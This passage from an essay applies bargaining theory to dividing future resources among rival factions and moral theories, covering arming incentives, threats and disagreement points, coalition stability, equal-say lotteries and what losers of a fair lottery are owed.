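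The test separates the cases in the table well. The pessimists' deal fails because no shared estimate of A's chance of winning would make both parties gain. A gains from a certain 55% only if that chance is below 55%, and B gains only if it is above 55%. The square-root parties who put their chances at 70% and 60% pass, because both would prefer their deal to the contest if they shared any estimate of A's chance between 34% and 75%. The deal gives them insurance, which they would want even if they settled their disagreement.

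The test also applies to refusing a deal. Suppose two parties value resources linearly, and one puts its own chance of winning at 70% while the other puts its own at 60%. Both would rather fight than accept an even split. No shared belief about the odds would make both prefer fighting, so the contest is a bet between them, and it is wasteful if fighting uses up any resources.

This reasoning requires beliefs to be open to correction in a way that tastes are not. Gilboa and colleagues concede that nobody can calculate the probability of a war in the Middle East the way they can for a fair coin toss. But it makes sense to ask an expert how likely a war is, though not whether you should like bananas. The odds of a struggle for the future also seem to be something an expert could estimate, so A and B could ask a neutral forecaster for them. That would work for a hypothetical deal, but in a real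 negotiation, a party that still trusts its own higher estimate of its chance of winning may prefer to fight.

One weakness of the test is that it accepts any shared belief, however strange, so its result depends on which possibilities one lists. If the list includes a war that ruins both sides, any division that gives each side something passes, because both would prefer it if they were sure such a war would happen. Gilboa and colleagues accept beliefs that no party holds, arguing that when some parties must be wrong, all of them might be. The economists Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong consider only beliefs that lie between the parties' own, which avoids this problem but assumes that the truth is also in that range.

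### Who counts as a party

The odds also depend on the list of contenders. When factions merge, their combined chance of winning may be higher than the sum of their separate chances, or lower if they quarrel. Merging can also change what their members will accept. Suppose 100 egoists with square-root utilities each have a 0.2% chance of winning everything. Each would accept a guaranteed 0.0004% of the stock instead, or 0.04% for all of them together. If they form a union with a 20% chance of winning and agree to share the prize equally, each would demand 0.04%, or 4% in total. Their combined chance is the same, but the union removes most of the risk that made them settle for so little. Tomasik compares such a union to a group insurance plan.

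Leaving a party out of the talks can matter as much as merging two parties. In an example from Treutlein, three players can help one another, but the third has little to offer. The Nash bargaining solution for all three gives the first two about 4.3 each and the third about 5.7. The first two could get 5 each by cooperating only with each other, so they have a reason to exclude the third.

A harder question concerns contenders who never appeared. Suppose that at an early date, A had a 64% chance of winning, B had 16%, and there was a 20% chance that a third faction, C, would form and beat both. C never formed, which raised A's chance to 80% and B's to 20%, and then A won. If A uses the early odds, it owes something to C's values as well as to B. If it updates on C never having formed, it has to explain why it shouldn't also update on B having lost.

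If A wants insurance, it has a practical reason to share with B and not C, because a partner who never exists can't give anything in return. B also exists to receive a share, but A could still provide something C might have wanted, such as leaving some planets wild, and Treutlein's model does weight each type of agent by its prior probability. The list of factions that might have formed also has no natural end, so the earlier the date A uses to set the odds, the more claimants it finds and the harder it is to estimate their chances.

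Fewer of these questions arise with moral theories. The credences belong to one person at one time, so there are no rival estimates to reconcile, and a theory has no private information about its own prospects. The person's present credences reflect everything they have learned, so there is more reason to use them than any earlier ones. Theories that nobody has thought of yet are the counterpart of C, and a careful person may reserve some credence for them.

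Credences still shift with reflection, which can upset trades over time. Suppose a person with equal credence in two theories follows the first in spending this year's donation and promises to follow the second next year. Before then, their credence in the second theory drops to 10%. Keeping the promise now seems to them to give far too much to a theory they have almost abandoned. Breaking it means that the second theory gave up its half of the first donation for very little. Lloyd's rule revises such contracts to fit the person's current credences. This is easier to accept here than between factions, because the person who changes their mind is also the only one who made the promise.

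## Power-seeking, threats and fairness

The parties can change their odds of winning as well as estimate them. If A's share of the stock rises with its chance of winning, A gains by arming, recruiting allies or sabotaging B, even if both sides expect to settle peacefully.

### Spending to raise the odds

Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2017), in *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, study two countries that turn part of a resource into arms and then fight or bargain over the rest. Each country's chance of winning a war is its own arms divided by the total. Suppose that A and B start with 50 units each, and that A spends g_A on arms and B spends g_B. A's expected payoff from a war is

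$$\frac{g_A}{g_A+g_B}\,(100-g_A-g_B)=\frac{100\,g_A}{g_A+g_B}-g_A$$

A keeps arming until one more unit of arms adds only one unit to the first term on the right, which happens when 100g_B = (g_A + g_B)². B does the same, so in equilibrium each puts 25 units into arms, half of the total resources between them. Each then has an even chance of winning and expects 25 units. If neither had armed, they could have had 50 each. But if B had no arms, A could put one unit into arms and be certain to win the other 99.

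The waste grows with the number of parties. With n equal parties, arms use up (n − 1)/n of all resources, which is two thirds for three parties and 90% for ten.

When utilities are linear, a peaceful division that follows the odds doesn't help, because each side gets what it would expect from the war. A deal can save whatever the fighting would destroy, but each side still arms beforehand to get better terms. Letting only part of the division depend on the odds would weaken this incentive. If a fraction t of the remaining stock is divided according to the odds and the rest is split equally, each side spends 50t/(1 + t) on arms.

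| Fraction that follows the odds | Each side's spending on arms | Each side's final share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 80% | 22.2 | 27.8 |
| 50% | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| 20% | 8.3 | 41.7 |
| None | 0 | 50.0 |

Nash's solution weakens the incentive to arm when war would be destructive. If fighting would destroy half of the stock, the two sides split that half equally by avoiding war and divide only the other half according to their odds of winning, so each spends 16.7 units on arms. If the solution is weighted by those odds, they divide the whole stock according to the odds, however destructive war would be, and each spends 25 units. Moral theories can't arm, so this drawback of the weights arises only between factions.

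In Garfinkel and Syropoulos's full model, where peace also allows the countries to trade, Nash bargaining always leads to some arming. At least one of two other rules, equal gains and equal sacrifice, leads to none if trade is valuable enough. Under equal sacrifice, each side gives up the same amount compared with the best deal it could hope for. Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002), in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, had already found that equal sacrifice leaves two evenly matched sides better off than equal gains or the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, because it depends least on what each would get by fighting. When the sides are very unequal, or the disputed resource matters little, no rule is clearly best for both.

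Fixing the odds at an earlier date removes the incentive to arm from then on, because new arms would shrink the stock of resources without changing anyone's share of it. But both sides must trust the deal. If each sees a 20% chance that the deal will collapse and lead to war, a fifth of what each side expects still depends on its real odds of winning, and each spends 8.3 units on arms. Announcing a future date for fixing the odds also encourages both sides to arm before then.

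People in experiments often spend even more than such models predict. Clarke and Sopher (2017), in *Bargaining Power with Endogenous Surplus*, had pairs of students divide their units between "defense" and a common pool. If a pair couldn't agree on how to split the pool, a draw gave it all to one of them, with odds that depended on their defense spending. In the version with the same odds formula as above, students with five units each spent 3.33 on average, close to the prediction of 3. When one had seven units and the other three, the richer student spent 4.38 on average, well above the predicted 3, and the poorer spent only 2.12. Clarke and Sopher cite a review in which 28 of 30 contest experiments found overspending. Their students were also more willing to compromise than the theory implied. The model predicted that every round would end in the draw, but across all versions 40% ended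 without it.

Unequal strength may make agreement harder. In an experiment by Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2017), when players chose their own demands, conflict became more likely as their fighting strengths became more unequal. When a mediator made a proposal instead, the balance of strength did not affect the likelihood of conflict.

A party may also have better uses for its effort than improving its odds. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers a person who has a billionth of all power and whose values nobody else will come to share. A lifetime of seeking power might multiply that power a hundredfold, which would add about a millionth of the value of total control. If many people would eventually share the person's values, the essay argues, the person could do more by slightly raising the chance that humanity survives or the quality of its future. That would protect the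 resources for all parties rather than raise one party's chance of winning them.

### Threats and the default

Being able to harm a rival is another way to gain an advantage. Suppose that A and B have equal chances of winning a stock of 100 units, and that A finds a way to poison B's homeland. Using the poison would gain A nothing and would be as bad for B as losing 100 units. If the default reflects the harm each side could do to the other, it moves from (0, 0) to (0, −100), and Nash's solution gives A the whole stock instead of half, even if A never uses the poison.

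In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* (2022), the pseudonymous forum writer Diffractor describes the same problem in a rule for parties that can pay each other. If one party gains an option that it doesn't care about and that its rival would pay $1,000 to avoid, the rule lets the first party demand $500.

Under the lottery default, A gains nothing by preparing the poison. If A wins the draw, it carries out its favourite option, which is still to take the stock and leave B's homeland alone. The draw and the deal are both still worth 50 to each side.

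The result changes if A likes the poisoning even slightly. If it is worth one unit to A, A's favourite option is to take the stock and poison B's homeland, which is worth 101 to A and −100 to B. The draw is then worth 50.5 to A and 0 to B, so Nash's solution gives A about 75 units and B about 25. A gets about 25 units more than it would without this preference, so it has a reason to pretend to be spiteful, or even to become so.

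A real contest is also less resistant to threats than the formula. Suppose A has no wish to poison anyone but builds a machine that will do it automatically if A wins without a deal. B's actual prospects without a deal are then as bad as if A were spiteful. Someone who uses the lottery to predict what happens without a deal therefore has to account for the machine, although someone who uses it as a standard of fairness can ignore it.

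Nash considered such threats in a later paper (1953), in which each player chooses a disagreement action to improve its bargaining position. Treutlein shows that this can leave a player worse off than not bargaining at all. In one example, two players get 3 each if both do what is best for themselves. The second player could reduce the first player's payoff to −3 by lowering its own payoff by 1. With (3, 3) as the disagreement point, Nash's solution gives both players 4. If the disagreement point is the threat instead, the first player gets 2.5 and the second gets 4.75.

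Treutlein doubts that people can commit to carrying out such threats and suggests that rational agents should refuse to give in to them. On this view, B should compare any deal with what A would do if it weren't trying to influence the talks.

Diffractor proposes a default built on that idea, in which each side's fallback must be its best response to the other's, so neither wants to do anything else if talks fail. The parties then split the gains from agreement equally. They may also coordinate their fallbacks through a shared random signal, as long as neither would gain by ignoring it (a correlated equilibrium). In Treutlein's example, carrying out the threat lowers the second player's own payoff by 1, so it can't be part of such a fallback.

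Nash's treatment of threats relies on the principle that having more options never hurts a party, which this proposal gives up. Diffractor illustrates why with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver whose car never had a steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent swerves. If the driver gets a steering wheel, the opponent can demand that they take turns swerving.

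A commenter objects that a driver who can choose any policy could choose to go straight if talks fail, because this would get them a better deal. Committing to harm can be rational for the same reason, so it isn't obvious that B may dismiss A's threat as a bluff. The commenter would prefer a default based on what really happens when negotiations fail. This is hard to observe if negotiations always succeed, so the commenter suggests using cases in which they fail.

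The lottery default largely meets Diffractor's condition in a winner-take-all contest, since the winner does what it most wants and the loser can't respond. It also avoids a problem Diffractor admits, that there are usually many correlated equilibria and no agreed way to choose between them. The lottery gives a single point once the parties know the odds and each party's favourite outcome. The other problem Diffractor admits is how to extend the rule to more than two parties, since what a group can achieve depends on whether everyone else cooperates or fights.

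No choice of default guarantees that nobody will carry out a threat. Forethought warns that even rare executed threats could destroy much of the value of the future. In its example, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice threatens to mistreat many of them unless Bob hands over resources. If he refuses and she goes ahead, the harm may outweigh a great deal of good elsewhere. If 1% of all resources go to executed threats and the rest to good uses, and a unit of harm counts 50 times as much as a unit of good, the total value is 0.99 − 0.5 = 0.49, about half of the possible maximum. If harm counts 100 times as much, the total is slightly below zero.

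Threats can do damage even if nobody carries them out. Forethought suggests that people with the best moral views may be less willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to those who are willing. It favours trying hard to prevent such threats, even if that takes considerable sacrifice, but doubts that every group would agree to a legal system that did so, or that the system would last. Forethought says it hasn't studied the problem in depth and that there is little public work on it, partly because writing about threats can encourage them.

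### Groups that walk away

In the earlier example of three equal factions, any two had a reason to leave the talks because together they could beat the third 80% of the time. Those odds follow if a side's chance of winning is proportional to the square of its strength, since a pair then has 2² = 4 against 1. If the chance is proportional to strength itself, as in the arms model, a pair wins two thirds of the time. An equal split already gives the pair two thirds of the stock, so with linear utilities it has no reason to leave.

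The prospect of destructive fighting can keep the three factions cooperating. If a war would destroy at least a sixth of the stock, a pair with an 80% chance of victory can expect at most two thirds of the original amount. The pair already gets that much from an equal split, so the split is stable.

In game theory, the core is the set of agreements that no group can improve on by leaving. Nash's solution can fall outside the core because it guarantees each party at least its default payoff but doesn't guarantee groups what they could get on their own. In Treutlein's earlier three-player example, it gives the first two players less than the 5 each they could get without the third. Payoffs of 5, 5 and 3 would be in the core, but the third player would gain nothing from the deal, since it gets 3 anyway.

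Treutlein proves that a stable agreement always exists if each party's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from all the parties, and if any group that leaves expects the others to choose the efficient compromise that is worst for it, but not to make deliberate threats. If the others would instead pursue their own goals separately, there may be no stable agreement. In one example, three players get 5, 5 and 15 if none of them cooperate. The first two could pursue a goal they share, which would give them 8 each but leave the third with at most 5. The pair won't accept less than 8 each, the third won't accept less than 15, and no outcome satisfies all three.

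The third player's 15 is a poor default because it assumes that the other two will never work together. A lottery default has the same fault if its odds ignore the alliances that would form. If A and B would join forces as soon as talks failed, C's chance of winning is 20%, even if it would be a third with each fighting alone. Moral theories can't form such alliances against the person who holds them, because that person decides how all of their resources are used.

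### Power and an equal say

Bargains of this kind favour powerful parties. In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik acknowledges that this conflicts with the common belief that everyone deserves an equal say, but he sees no way to avoid it. He adds that a party may care equally about every living thing, but its influence on the outcome still depends on its power.

In one example, a farmer who still believes in slavery wants nobody to change his mind. Tomasik says that a compromise would nonetheless be at least 99% against slavery, because its opponents have far more power. This is the right result, but the same method would have favoured slavery wherever slaveholders held most of the power.

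Another objection to dividing future resources by fighting strength is that the strongest party may use its share terribly. The method also rewards people for putting effort into gaining control of powerful technology, such as advanced AI, rather than into making it safe.

One alternative is to give every person an equal chance in the lottery. If 30 million people support A and 70 million support B, the odds are 30/70 whatever weapons each side has. Splitting a faction in two no longer changes its total odds, because the odds depend only on how many people support each side. This lottery has its own incentive problems, since each side gains by winning converts or raising more children who share its views. Dividing the resources soon would limit this. The lottery also gives the people alive at the time control over everyone who comes later, unless future people count too.

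A strong faction may refuse such terms. If A and B have equal numbers of supporters, an equal chance per person gives each side half of the stock. But if A has linear utility and an 80% chance of winning a war, it will prefer half of the stock to fighting only if the war would destroy at least 37.5% of the stock. Equal chances are therefore most useful where nobody can fight, where fighting would be very destructive, or where a winner wants a standard for sharing what it has won.

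Another proposal is to reward people for the good they did before the resources are divided, but this can encourage gambling. Suppose someone would have a 10% chance of averting a global disaster if they led a project, while another person would have a 15% chance. If whoever averts the disaster receives a large share of future resources, a selfish person may prefer to lead the project rather than step aside.

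### What the loser is owed

Even with fair odds, a loser may ask why they should accept the result. In *Good reasons for losers*, Spiekermann (2022) argues that equal chances beforehand are not enough, and that it should also be possible to tell the loser truthfully that they could easily have won. "Easily" means that a small change would have made them the winner, so this can be true even of someone whose chance was low.

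A coin toss meets this standard, because the slightest difference in the throw could have changed the result. Suppose an official instead gives a scarce good to whichever of two people was conceived on an even date. Nobody knows the dates, so each person's chance is one half as far as anyone can tell. But a child conceived on another day would almost certainly have had different genes. Spiekermann assumes that this would have been a different person, which means the loser could not have won.

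A true lottery can fail in a subtler way if it took place long ago. Some Dutch universities used to allocate places by lot. Suppose an official reuses those lottery numbers 25 years later to decide who gets some other good. The loser could have drawn a better number, but would then have studied in another city, made different friends and become quite a different person.

Spiekermann concludes that a good lottery should pass four tests. The same person who lost must have been able to win, a small change must have been enough to reverse the result, the imagined winner must be psychologically similar to the actual loser, and that similarity must be as close for one possible loser as for the other. Passing these tests shows respect for the losers as the people they are, and spares them from learning that their hopes were always empty.

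The philosopher Johann Frick disagrees. He compares two vaccines that would each kill 1,000 of a million children. One kills through random complications, and the other kills children with certain genes, who can't be identified in time. If the odds look the same to everyone, Frick sees no important difference. He points out that nobody would have good reason to refuse a small payment to swap a ticket in a truly random lottery for one with the same apparent odds in a lottery whose winning number was already fixed. This is persuasive about what to choose beforehand, but Spiekermann is concerned with what one can honestly say to the losers afterwards, and the children with the fatal genes never had a chance of surviving the vaccine.

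Another objection is that if the laws of physics determine everything, no loser could ever have won. Spiekermann replies that no human could predict a well-thrown coin even with the best possible evidence, whereas a genetic test could identify the doomed children. Spiekermann therefore counts the coin toss as a matter of chance, even in a deterministic world.

Whether a contest for the future passes these tests depends on what decides it. If a storm scatters one side's fleet shortly before the final battle, the loser could easily have won. If A was more competent all along and nobody knew, B would have needed different abilities to win. A contest decided by a lucky event that started a century of growing dominance also fails, because a B that won would have had a different history from the B that lost. The results can also differ between the sides. If everything depended on whether B's soldiers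 were disciplined, A could have lost without being any different, but B could have won only by being different. Drawing lots peacefully just before the division passes all four tests.

Hidden competence therefore weakens one argument for sharing and one against it. A can say that it was always going to win, so it had no real risk to insure against and insurance gave it no reason to share. B can reply that it never had a real chance, so A can't justify keeping everything by saying that B lost a fair gamble.

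Spiekermann's argument also assumes that the claimants have equally strong claims to an indivisible good. Spiekermann notes John Broome's view that when claims differ in strength, each claimant's chance should be proportional to the strength of its claim. A's 80% chance reflects its power, which need not match the strength of its claim. And because A and B can divide the stock, neither has to be left with nothing. The fact that B could easily have won doesn't explain why it should get only 20%.
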